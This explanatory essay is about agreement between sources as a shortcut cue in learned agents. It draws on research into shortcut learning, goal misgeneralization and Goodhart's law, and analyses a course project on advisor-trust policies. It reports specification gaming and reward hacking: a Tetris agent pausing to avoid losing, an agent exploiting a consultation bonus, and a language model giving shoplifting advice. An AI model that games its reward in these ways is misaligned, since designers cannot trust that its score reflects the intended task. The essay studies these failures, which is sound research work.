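# Agreement as a shortcut in learned agents: why it looks competent and how it fails

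## What a shortcut is and why agreement works as a cue

In machine learning, a shortcut is a learned rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. The rule relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer during training and may have little to do with the task. Agreement between two sources can be such a cue. A program that cannot check an answer can still detect when another program, a person or a document gives the same one. Independent sources agree more often on truths than on errors, so acting on a match usually works, but it fails when the second source becomes unreliable or merely copies the first.

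A pupil has multiple-choice homework with four options per question. The teacher gives one mark for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a blank. Before handing in the sheet, the pupil compares answers with a friend. The pupil's way of deciding what to write, given the question and the friend's answer, is a *policy*, a mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. The marks are the *reward*, the number that training is meant to increase. The friend's answer is a *cue*, an input the pupil can act on whether or not it helps identify the right option. Agreement with the friend can serve as a *proxy*, a measurable signal used in place of the actual goal, which here is correctness.

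Suppose the pupil settles on the rule "write the answer if it matches, otherwise leave a blank". This is an agreement-only rule because it depends only on whether two answers match. It earns good marks all term. Then the friend moves away and a much weaker classmate takes the seat. This is a *distribution shift*, a change between the conditions of training and those of use. The rule now earns far lower marks, which shows that it was a shortcut.

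Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, makes policy and reward exact. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, and a reward function R(s, a) attaches a number to each action in each state. The policy's score is its expected return,

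$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The formula has no term for the reasons behind an action. Two policies that choose the same actions in every state that training visits have the same return, whatever computation produces those actions.

### Rules that earn the same score

A more careful pupil might trust a match only when the friend has a good record in the subject and worked alone. As long as the same able friend sits in the next seat, this pupil and one who relies on agreement alone will give the same answers and leave the same blanks. Both get the same marks, so the marks give no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

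*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout (in-distribution data, drawn from the same conditions as the training set). When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance. The network had learned position, which testing only on pictures with the original layout would not have revealed.

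*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes the problem in general terms. A learning system selects a function from a large family according to its score on the training data. If two functions with different network parameters both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data, the training score can't distinguish between them. Which one the system learns then depends on inductive bias and on random effects such as the network's starting values.

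Inductive bias is the set of built-in assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the architecture, the training data, the loss function that measures error, and the optimisation method. Their star-and-moon network shows why architecture matters. A convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

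Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured the bias directly. They built training sets in which several cues predicted the label perfectly, so that every small object might also be blue and square. Then they tested the networks on mixed combinations, where each cue pointed to a different label. With simple shapes in three classes, a feed-forward network and a vision transformer both followed colour almost always. When the researchers scored them by any other cue, their accuracy was one in three, the same as guessing. A third architecture, a ResNet, relied on colour less completely. The order of preference among cues was consistent across ten random initialisations, and when the researchers removed colour, scale took its place. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends the same procedure for any model, labelling the mixed items by each candidate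 cue in turn and checking which labelling fits the model's outputs.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ordering by description length. Simple cues have short descriptions, and the parameter settings that implement them take up far more of the space that training searches. If so, agreement should be an easy cue to learn, since comparing two answers takes much less computation than working out which is right. This is an extrapolation, because their data were coloured shapes and faces, with no second source to agree with.

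Chance also affects what an agent learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained predictors for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the random elements of a training run. The predictors scored alike on held-out data from the training conditions but diverged on stress tests, which each probe a particular behaviour. Training can therefore return a bad predictor even when a good one with an equally high score exists. A developer who finds no agreement shortcut in one trained agent therefore can't assume that another agent, trained with the same code but a different seed, also lacks one.

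### Two routes to an agreement shortcut

An agreement-only rule can grow out of a faulty reward or out of a sound one.

Suppose the teacher has no time to check the answers and gives a mark whenever two pupils' answers match. The pupils can then get full marks by writing A for every question, even though only a quarter of their answers are right if the correct options are spread evenly among the four letters. This is called *specification gaming*. The learner successfully learns to score well on the reward it was given, but the designer chose the wrong reward. Geirhos and colleagues cite an algorithm that, instead of learning to play Tetris, learned to pause the game so that it would never lose.

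In the other route, the teacher marks against the answer key, and agreement itself earns nothing. The pupil learns to rely on agreement because it predicts the mark, and keeps relying on it after it stops doing so. Shah and colleagues call the general pattern *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions even though its training reward was correct. One of their cases is an agent that keeps following its guide after the guide starts leading it astray.

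Another of their cases is a small grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. Shields give no points but protect against monsters. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes, in which the agent often destroyed them all. It kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, even though the reward had been correct throughout. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

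For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be able to do the intended task in the new setting. A pupil who could solve the questions alone but waits for a match fits this definition. A pupil who never learned the subject is also using a shortcut, but fails for lack of ability, so that failure is not goal misgeneralization.

The routes are easiest to tell apart by the reward at the moment of failure. Pupils who write A everywhere keep getting full marks from the careless teacher, so more training only strengthens the habit. Pupils marked against the answer key lose marks when they fail, and further training can correct the failure. Shah and colleagues observed such a correction in a second grid world, where an agent earned reward by chopping trees that regrow faster when more of them are standing. The agent learned to chop, cut down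 all the trees in most of its environments, earned almost nothing for a long time and eventually learned to chop less. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and no amount of learning could bring them back.

Failures in deployed systems are harder to classify, because doing so requires knowing what the feedback favoured, and often nobody outside the developer does. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues call this a possible case of goal misgeneralization, because the people rating its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded such advice.

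The faulty-reward route is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. The basketball and umbrella examples below are from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019).

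- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects its noise, so a basketball team picked by height alone plays less well than its height suggests.
- Extremal: strong selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal, as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
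- Adversarial: another agent with different aims manipulates the proxy, like the people who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Rewarding agreement fails mainly in the causal way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. A model that scores answers may learn to use length as a feature, and selecting for its scores then yields longer answers of no higher quality. Agreement and correctness also tend to have a common cause. Two pupils who work alone tend to match because both have found the right option. If they are rewarded for matching, they can match without finding it.

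Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation itself causes the statistical relation between goal and proxy to collapse. By that definition, Goodhart's law doesn't cover the sound-reward route. Nobody rewards the pupil for matching the friend, and the link between matching and correctness breaks because the friend moved away, not because of optimisation pressure. However, Manheim and Garrabrant also count prediction outside the range of the training sample as a form of the extremal mechanism, which would bring the sound-reward route under the law. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, takes a narrower view, objecting that even the regressional form seems foreign to what Goodhart meant. The strict reading of the definition is more useful for agreement because it separates failures that need different remedies. A designer fixes a Goodhart failure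 by changing the reward, whereas a failure under a sound reward calls for more varied training conditions, as in the grid world with monsters.

Optimising a flawed proxy does not always do harm. Karwowski and colleagues paired true rewards with proxies of varying closeness in many small artificial environments and increased the optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the danger depends on the tail of the proxy's error, meaning how often very large errors occur. With normally distributed errors, the correlation between proxy and goal fades extremely slowly, but with a thick enough tail it can become negative among the highest-scoring options. They mostly assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free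 and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They found a "benign" case, in which the goal keeps rising although its correlation with the proxy vanishes, and a "strong" case, in which the goal falls to its minimum.

Neither theorem applies directly to a single match. A match is a yes-or-no signal, so it has no tail. Its error also depends on the goal by construction, since a match can overstate correctness only when the answer is wrong.

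### How much evidence a match provides

The figures below show how much a match should raise confidence in an answer, using the earlier example of the pupil whose teacher uses the answer key. They are calculated from assumed accuracies, not measured in an experiment.

Let *a* be the pupil's accuracy, *b* the friend's and *k* the number of options. Assume that their errors are independent, so that the friend is no more likely to slip where the pupil slips, and that each of them spreads wrong answers evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong options. Take *a* = 0.78, *b* = 0.8 and *k* = 4. Out of 1,000 questions the pupil gets 780 right, and on 624 of those the friend is right too, so they match. The pupil gets 220 wrong. The friend also errs on 44 of these and lands on the same wrong option a third of the time, which gives about 15 more matches. Of roughly 639 matches, 624 are correct, a share of 0.977.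 In general,

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{match})=\frac{ab}{ab+\dfrac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1}}.$$

Odds make the structure plainer:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{(k-1)\,b}{1-b}.$$

The first factor is the pupil's odds of being right before comparing answers. The second is the evidence the match adds, which depends only on the friend and the number of options.

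| Friend's accuracy (*b*) | Evidence factor | Chance the pupil is right, given a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 0.977 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.914 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.727 |

*Calculated with a = 0.78 and k = 4.*

Agreement with a friend who is wrong half the time still raises the probability that the pupil's answer is right from 0.78 to 0.914, because wrong answers are spread over several options and so match less often than right ones. If the friend's accuracy is 0.25, the friend is guessing, and a match carries no information because it is equally likely whether the pupil is right or wrong. Below that accuracy, a match counts slightly against the answer.

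Much of this strength depends on the assumption that wrong answers are spread across different options. If every wrong answer goes to the same tempting option, all 44 shared errors become matches and the figure drops from 0.977 to 0.934. Errors that several models share weaken the evidence further, which matters for any agent that follows a panel.

Copying does more damage. Suppose that the friend copies the pupil's answer with probability *c* and otherwise works alone. Then

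$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{match})=\frac{a\,[\,c+(1-c)\,b\,]}{a\,[\,c+(1-c)\,b\,]+(1-a)\left[c+(1-c)\dfrac{1-b}{k-1}\right]}.$$

With *b* = 0.8 and copying half the time, the evidence factor falls from 12 to about 1.7, and the chance that a matching answer is right falls from 0.977 to 0.857. With constant copying it is 0.78, the same as the pupil had without the friend. Yet the share of questions on which the two match rises from 64% with no copying to 82% with copying half the time and 100% with constant copying, so someone who watched only the rate of agreement would see what looks like steady improvement.

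A learner picks up the cue because using it earns more marks. A pupil who writes down every answer earns 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56 marks per question on average. A pupil who writes only matched answers earns 0.624 − 0.015, or 0.61, because an unmatched answer is right only 43% of the time and is better left blank. Agreement can therefore do more than break ties between rules with equal scores, since using it here scores higher than ignoring the friend. D'Amour and colleagues call failures that arise this way structural. Their example is a skin cancer image classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink recorded a judgement that the picture alone might not contain, so the best-scoring predictor had to use it, but it would be missing once the classifier had to make the diagnosis itself. In a structural failure, every seed tends to produce the same defect.

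### Four ways to corrupt the cue

The direct way to find out whether an agent relies on agreement is a counterfactual test, which changes only the cue and checks whether the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues call these tests contrastive evaluations. They compare one matched pair of examples at a time, so they can reveal a shift in behaviour that an average could hide. Geirhos and colleagues describe a related design that sets two cues against each other. For example, standard networks label a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant.

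An experimenter can change the agreement cue in four ways that cover the cases of interest: *remove* the second source, *randomise* its answers, make it *copy* the agent, or *invert* it so that it always gives a wrong answer. The table shows how each change affects two pupils, one who writes an answer only when it matches the friend's and one who adopts whatever the friend has written.

| Friend's answers | Share of questions that match | Chance the pupil's own answer is right, given a match | Marks per question, writing only matches | Marks per question, adopting the friend's answer |
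|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (accuracy 0.8, independent) | 64% | 0.977 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Removed | none | no matches | 0 | 0 |
| Randomised | 25% | 0.78 | 0.14 | −0.50 |
| Copied from the pupil | 100% | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Inverted | 7% | 0 | −0.07 | −1.00 |

*Calculated with a = 0.78 and k = 4. The "Removed" row assumes that both pupils leave the sheet blank when there is no friend.*

A pupil who ignores the friend earns 0.56 marks in every row. While the friend is intact, all three policies score within 0.05 marks of one another, so a teacher who saw only the term's results would have trouble telling them apart.

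Randomising and copying both make a match worthless, but they have opposite effects on the match-only pupil. With random answers, that pupil leaves three quarters of the sheet blank. With copied answers, the pupil accepts everything, including 220 wrong answers in every thousand. Marks fall by only 0.05, so copying is the hardest of the four to notice from results alone. Inversion, where the friend is always wrong, separates the two habits most sharply. The pupil who waits for a match loses little because matches are rare, while the pupil who adopts the friend's answer gets every question wrong.

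## An agent that must decide whether to trust an advisor

The pupil in the earlier example could leave a question blank. An agent with an advisor often can't, and must give either its own answer or the advisor's. Machine learning researchers study this choice under the name *learning to defer*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together: a classifier that predicts an answer, and a rejector that decides case by case whether the classifier or a human expert should answer. The best possible rejector follows a rule that Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write as

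$$r^*(x)=\mathbb{I}\left[P(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_{k}P(y=k\mid x)\right],$$

where *x* is the case, *y* the right answer and *m* the expert's answer. The indicator 𝕀 equals 1, meaning "defer", when the condition in brackets holds. In words, the system hands over a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the best available classifier.

A rejector of this kind decides before it sees the expert's answer, so it can't use agreement as a cue. Agreement becomes available when an agent sees both answers before choosing one. *Learning Structured Trust Policies from Uncertainty, Advisor Signals, and Agreement*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Ancone and Chen, studies that situation. It uses simulated data and only three random seeds per training method, so small differences in its results mean little. But the environment is simple enough to calculate exactly what an agreement-only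 rule would score.

### Ten questions with an unknown advisor

Each episode consists of ten four-choice questions and one advisor. At the start, the program draws the advisor's reliability *r*, the chance that its answer is right, from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. It keeps *r* fixed for the episode and hides it from the agent. The questions come from a generated set of 50,000 on arithmetic, probability and causal reasoning, but the policy never reads them. The program also generates the advisor's answers and the agent's own. The agent's answers are right 78% of the time. The policy only chooses between the two answers, and it earns one point when its choice is correct.

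The policy bases that choice on eight numbers. Four describe the current question:

- an estimate of the chance that the agent's own answer is right, from a small network trained beforehand;
- the advisor's tone, confident or hedged, which has no relation to correctness;
- whether the advisor's reasoning looks sound, which is imperfectly related to correctness;
- whether the two answers agree.

The other four summarise the episode so far: how many questions have gone by, how often the agent has taken the advisor's answer, how often the advisor has been right, and how often the two have agreed. Ancone and Chen had to redefine the advisor's observed accuracy to make it useful. They first counted every consultation, but the statistic barely differed between advisors, because when the two answers match, they are either both right or both wrong. The final version counts only consultations where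 the answers differ, and is set to 0.5 until the first of these.

Both training variants use PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In both, training starts with the best advisor alone, then adds the middling one, and uses all three for the last 80%.

*Heuristic* is plain PPO with one addition, a bonus of 0.1 for taking the advisor's answer on any of the first three questions, meant to encourage the agent to gather evidence early. *Adaptive* keeps that bonus and adds two mechanisms during training. On the first disagreement of each episode, the program forces the agent to take the advisor's answer. Whenever taking the advisor's answer replaces a wrong answer with a right one, the agent receives an extra 0.7. Heuristic's learning rate is also three times higher, so comparing the variants doesn't isolate the effect of the two mechanisms.

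### Accuracy and the balanced composite

| Policy | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, disagreements only | Balanced composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 0.780 | 0.611 | 0.500 |
| Always take advisor's answer | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| Heuristic | 0.792 | 0.655 | 0.549 |
| Adaptive | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.637 |

*Ancone and Chen's averages over three seeds and five reliability levels: the three used in training, plus 0.05 and 0.95.*

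Two trained policies and a rule that ignores the advisor are within two percentage points of each other in accuracy over all questions. The environment leaves little room for a larger difference. Suppose a policy knew the hidden variable *r* exactly but could not tell which individual answers were right. It would keep its own answer with the two weaker advisors and defer to the strongest. Its average accuracy over the training levels would be (0.78 + 0.78 + 0.80)/3, or 0.787, which is less than one percentage point above the 0.78 it would get by always keeping its own answer.

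Questions on which the two answers match also dilute the score, since the choice can't affect the result there. Earlier research on how people take advice from AI systems excludes such cases. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ask a person to decide, then show the advice, then allow a revision. They leave out every case in which the advice confirms the first decision, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advisor or on their own judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human's.

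Scoring disagreements alone still rewards a policy for siding with whichever party is usually right. With a poor advisor, 80% to 87% of disagreements in Ancone and Chen's environment are cases where the agent is right and the advisor wrong, so blanket loyalty does well. They therefore give equal weight to two kinds of disagreement:

$$\text{composite}=\tfrac12\Big[P(\text{keep own}\mid\text{own right, advisor wrong})+P(\text{take advisor's}\mid\text{own wrong, advisor right})\Big].$$

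They call the first term loyalty and the second deferral. Schemmer and colleagues had measured the same two abilities in people, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports them separately as relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. A policy that always keeps its own answer has a loyalty of 1 and a deferral of 0, while one that always takes the advisor's answer has a loyalty of 0 and a deferral of 1. Both policies score 0.5, the same as choosing between the two answers at random.

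The composite's excess over 0.5 is half the difference between how often the policy takes the advisor's answer when only the advisor is right and how often it does so when only the agent is right. Adaptive's 0.637 therefore means that it took the advisor's answer about 27 percentage points more often when only the advisor was right than when only the agent was. For Heuristic, the difference was about 10 percentage points. Adaptive's composite was 0.08 to 0.10 higher at every reliability level, but the lead was statistically significant only at levels up to 0.5.

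The composite doesn't measure whether the agent has worked out how good the advisor is. The policy that uses the exact value of *r* defers to the best advisor in every disagreement and never defers to the others. It therefore behaves like a fixed rule within any one reliability level and scores exactly 0.5. A high composite is evidence that the agent can tell good advice from bad within an episode, mostly from cues such as the quality of the reasoning.

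Ancone and Chen measure this with a slope, the composite at *r* = 0.8 minus the composite at *r* = 0.2. Adaptive's slope was +0.069 ± 0.011, and Heuristic's was +0.057 ± 0.050, with one seed stuck on a single action. Adaptive's positive slope suggests that its behaviour shifted with the advisor's record, because the link between the reasoning cue and correctness is the same at every level of *r*. But the policy with perfect knowledge of *r* has a slope of zero, so a larger slope doesn't necessarily mean better inference.

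Equal weighting can also favour a policy that gives worse answers. With the worst advisor, if errors are independent, only the agent is right on 62.4% of questions and only the advisor is right on 4.4%. If the agent moves from full loyalty and no deferral to a loyalty of 0.9 and a deferral of 0.3, its composite rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but its accuracy falls by about five percentage points. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring mistakes in lost payoff. They distinguish losses caused by deferring too often or too rarely from losses caused by deferring on the wrong cases. The composite mainly reflects the second kind.

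Language models, too, can react to evidence without acting well on it. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with imperfect partners, in which the cheapest action at each of three stages could be calculated exactly. They also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed only in the evidence about the partner or in how the partner behaved. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its action in all 36 pairs, but chose the best action for both histories in only 86.1% of them. In one scenario, the ordinary contract was cheapest after a partner succeeded, and a performance contract was cheapest after a failure. Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and a still more protective one after the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to optimal reliance, making the best choice at every stage in 96.9% of scenarios.

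### The agreement-only rule worked through

Ancone and Chen measured how strongly each input correlated with the choice to take the advisor's answer. For Heuristic, their feature figure shows correlations of 0.88 for agreement, 0.34 for reasoning quality, and 0.08 or below for every other input. For Adaptive, the text lists 0.85 for reasoning quality, 0.40 for agreement and 0.16 for the advisor's observed accuracy, while the figure shows 0.77, 0.29 and 0.22. Ancone and Chen don't explain the difference, but the three inputs rank in the same order in both.

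Heuristic therefore came close to following a simple rule of taking the advisor's answer when it matches and otherwise keeping its own. The figure shows the size of each correlation but not its sign. However, the opposite rule would have produced an accuracy near the advisor's average of 0.5 rather than 0.792. Ancone and Chen list agreement-only rules among the shortcuts that Heuristic adopts, depending on the seed.

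What follows is a derivation, not a result from their report. They retrained agents without the agreement input but never corrupted that input in a trained agent.

Suppose the agent's own answer is right with probability 0.78 and the advisor's with probability *r*. The rule outputs the advisor's answer when the flag reads "match" and the agent's own answer when it reads "no match". Since a match means the two answers are the same, the output is always the agent's own answer. The advisor therefore has no influence, and accuracy stays at 0.78 whatever the value of *r*. An observer would still see an agent that consults often, takes advice only when it is consistent with its own view, and never loses accuracy because of a bad advisor.

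If the flag is inverted, the rule always outputs the advisor's answer, and accuracy falls to *r*. When the two answers match, the flag reads "no match" and the rule outputs its own answer, which is also the advisor's. When they differ, the flag reads "match" and the rule outputs the advisor's answer. If a fair coin sets the flag, the rule is equally likely to output either answer when they differ, and accuracy is the average of 0.78 and *r*, (0.78 + *r*)/2.

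| Agreement flag | Answer the rule gives | Accuracy, *r* = 0.2 | Accuracy, *r* = 0.5 | Accuracy, *r* = 0.8 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | always its own | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Random | either one, by coin toss | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| Inverted | always the advisor's | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

*Calculated for the agreement-only rule, with the agent's own accuracy at 0.78.*

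The composite stays at 0.5 in every row because the rule never distinguishes one disagreement from another. This correctly shows that the rule has no skill, but it hides a fall in accuracy from 0.78 to 0.20. Accuracy with the flag intact is also misleading on its own, since the policy matches the best fixed rule and scores slightly above Adaptive. Testing accuracy under corruption exposes the problem, but only if the test includes a bad advisor, because inverting the flag with the best advisor raises accuracy by two points.

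Removing the cue can do as much damage as inverting it, depending on the software's default for a missing flag. If the default is "no match", the rule keeps its own answers and nothing changes, but if it is "match", the rule takes the advisor's answer every time. If the advisor copies the agent, accuracy stays at 0.78 and the composite can't be calculated, because there are no disagreements to score.

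The real Heuristic relied on more than agreement. Its composite of 0.549 and its partial use of reasoning quality show some ability to pick between answers. Still, retraining it without the agreement input raised its composite by 0.02. This fits the derivation, in which a flag that has the same value for both kinds of disagreement adds nothing to this score.

The bonus for early consultation probably explains why training produced a habit that never changes an answer. On a match, taking the advisor's answer earns 0.1 at no risk. On a disagreement with either of the two weaker advisors, it loses about half a point or more on average, far more than the bonus. So during the first three questions, an agent that can't yet tell the advisors apart earns the most by consulting on matches and keeping its own answer otherwise. After that the bonus stops, but the two actions earn the same on a match,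 so the task reward doesn't train the habit away. If this is right, Heuristic's agreement rule is a small case of specification gaming. The designers wanted the agent to gather evidence and rewarded it for consulting, but consulting on a match earned the bonus without adding anything to the advisor's observed accuracy. Ancone and Chen did not report a run without the bonus, which would test this explanation.

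### Making the advisor's reliability learnable

Heuristic barely used the advisor's observed accuracy (correlation 0.04). Ancone and Chen describe a chicken-and-egg problem. Until the agent takes the advisor's answer on a disagreement, the observed accuracy stays at 0.5 and carries no information, so the policy can't learn how to use it. And as long as the policy has no use for the statistic, it has no reason to accept the downside of such a consultation.

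Forcing the agent to defer on the first disagreement breaks the circle, and the agent can learn a lot from that one trial. If errors are independent and wrong answers are spread evenly, the best advisor is right on 49% of disagreements and the worst on 6%. A success is therefore more than eight times as likely with the best advisor as with the worst. A failure is weaker evidence, since even the best advisor is wrong in about half of disagreements.

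The bonus of 0.7 makes *r* more useful to the agent. Under the plain reward, knowing *r* adds only about 0.007 points per question. With the bonus, deferring to the best advisor on every disagreement earns the agent 0.92 points per question in training, compared with 0.78 for keeping its own answer. Averaged over the three advisors, the gain from knowing *r* rises to about 0.048 points, roughly seven times as much.

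The bonus makes a rescued answer worth 1.7 points while a correct answer of the agent's own is still worth 1, so training favours deferral even in some cases where the agent's own answer is more likely to be right. Adaptive's accuracy of 0.773 is a little below that of never deferring, as one would expect from this reward. Its better composite score may come partly from the changed incentives as well as from better judgement. A policy that almost always keeps its own answer has a composite score close to 0.5 however well it could judge the advisor, and the bonus leads the policy to defer more often.

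Adaptive did learn to vary its trust. In sample episodes, it took a reliable advisor's answer on most questions. With an unreliable advisor, it tried the advice early, found it wrong and went back to its own answers. When the advisor was right 95% of the time, more often than any advisor in training, Adaptive's accuracy was 9.6 points higher than if it had always kept its own answer. Always taking the advisor's answer would have raised accuracy by 17 points.

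It is harder to say which inputs made this possible. Ancone and Chen credit the advisor's observed accuracy, and retraining without it lowered Adaptive's composite by 0.05. But retraining without the advisor's tone lowered the composite by the same amount, even though tone is unrelated to correctness in this environment. With three seeds, a change of that size may be random variation in training. Removing reasoning quality lowered the composite the most, by 0.12.

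The agent could also learn about an advisor's reliability without consulting it, because the running agreement rate is one of the eight inputs, although Ancone and Chen write that consulting is the only way. An agent that is right 78% of the time should match the best advisor on about 64% of questions and the worst on about 21%. The agent can therefore learn a good deal about an advisor from the rate over many questions, as long as the advisor works independently, but it can't use the flag for a single question to decide which side of a disagreement to take. Adaptive's choices correlated only weakly with the rate, at 0.13.

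Mou and colleagues face the same shortage of feedback with human experts, whose accuracy changes over a working day. They cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their system uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, to factor the expert's recent record into the decision to defer. In use, the system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only for the cases it hands over. In training, the researchers supply the expert's true result at every step, so the network can learn how to interpret the record without exploring. This is simpler than forced consultation, but it requires a training set with the expert's answer to every case.

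A designer can also program the inference by hand. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) treats the quality of a source of suggestions as another hidden fact about the world, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to update a probability for each possible quality level. One of the test problems was Tag, a game in which the agent hunts a moving opponent. Without suggestions, the agent scored an average of −10.7 per round. An agent that followed every suggestion averaged −3.3 with a good source but −13.7 with a poor one, which was worse than having no suggestions. The agent that estimated the source's quality averaged −2.8 with the good source and −8.0 with the poor one, so both sources improved its score. The method depends on a model of how good and bad sources choose their suggestions, which the designers supplied.

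### Inverting the cue behind the better policy

Ancone and Chen corrupted one cue in their trained agents, reasoning quality. When they randomised it, both policies performed modestly worse. When they inverted it, so that sound-looking reasoning accompanied wrong answers, the drop was three to five times larger. With the cue inverted and an advisor at reliability 0.8, Adaptive's composite fell to 0.187. Adaptive took the advisor's answer about 63 percentage points more often when only the agent was right than when only the advisor was. Heuristic, which relied less on the cue, had a much smaller drop.

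The collapse shows that Adaptive depended on the inverted signal, since inverting a signal can badly hurt only a policy that depends on it. Ancone and Chen also take the collapse as direct evidence that Adaptive understood how reasoning quality relates to good advice. That doesn't follow, because every shortcut fails in the same way. The agreement-only rule drops from 0.78 to 0.20 when its flag is inverted, and it has no understanding of advice. If the simulated advisor's confident tone had happened to go with right answers in training, a policy that trusted confident advisors would have collapsed just as dramatically when that link was reversed.

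The figure of 0.187 needs careful interpretation, even as a measure of dependence. Randomising a cue removes its link with correctness, while an exact inversion makes a helpful link equally harmful. If nothing else changes, inversion should therefore reduce performance about twice as much as randomising does, but the observed reduction was three to five times as large. Either the attack tied sound-looking reasoning to errors more tightly than training had tied it to right answers, or the failures had further effects through the running statistics.

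A better test of sound learning is whether the agent stops relying on a cue that has become misleading. Adaptive could have done this because its inputs included the advisor's record on disagreements, and a run of failures should have sent it back to its own answers. Using only its own answers would have returned the composite to 0.5. The composite was 0.187, so the policy kept trusting sound-looking reasoning after that reasoning had misled it. However, with an advisor this reliable, a ten-question episode contains only three or four disagreements, which leaves little time to recover. Longer episodes would show whether the policy can recover.

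Ancone and Chen also defend the cue itself, arguing that sound reasoning is one of the better signs of a trustworthy answer in real life. This is true by construction in their environment, but the evidence from people is less encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to AI advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Schemmer and colleagues reviewed five earlier studies of explanations and found improvement in some, harm in others and no effect in several conditions. An explanation that looks sound can make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at rejecting bad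 advice.

An agent that keeps checking its advisors against verified results can withstand a good deal of misleading reasoning. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, gave a language model six other models as advisors and replaced a growing share of their responses with fluent, on-topic ones that ended in a wrong answer. Their system uses past verified answers to estimate how reliable each advisor is on similar questions, and how reliable the central model is alone. It consults the advisors only when they seem likely to help. On the harder set of tasks, the model Qwen3-14B scored 66.5% alone. When it read the advisors' responses without these reliability estimates, its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 50.6% as the misleading share rose from zero to 100%. With the estimates, the share of questions on which it consulted advisors fell from 90% to 21% over the same range, and its accuracy fell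 from 76.1% to 68.6%, still above its score alone.

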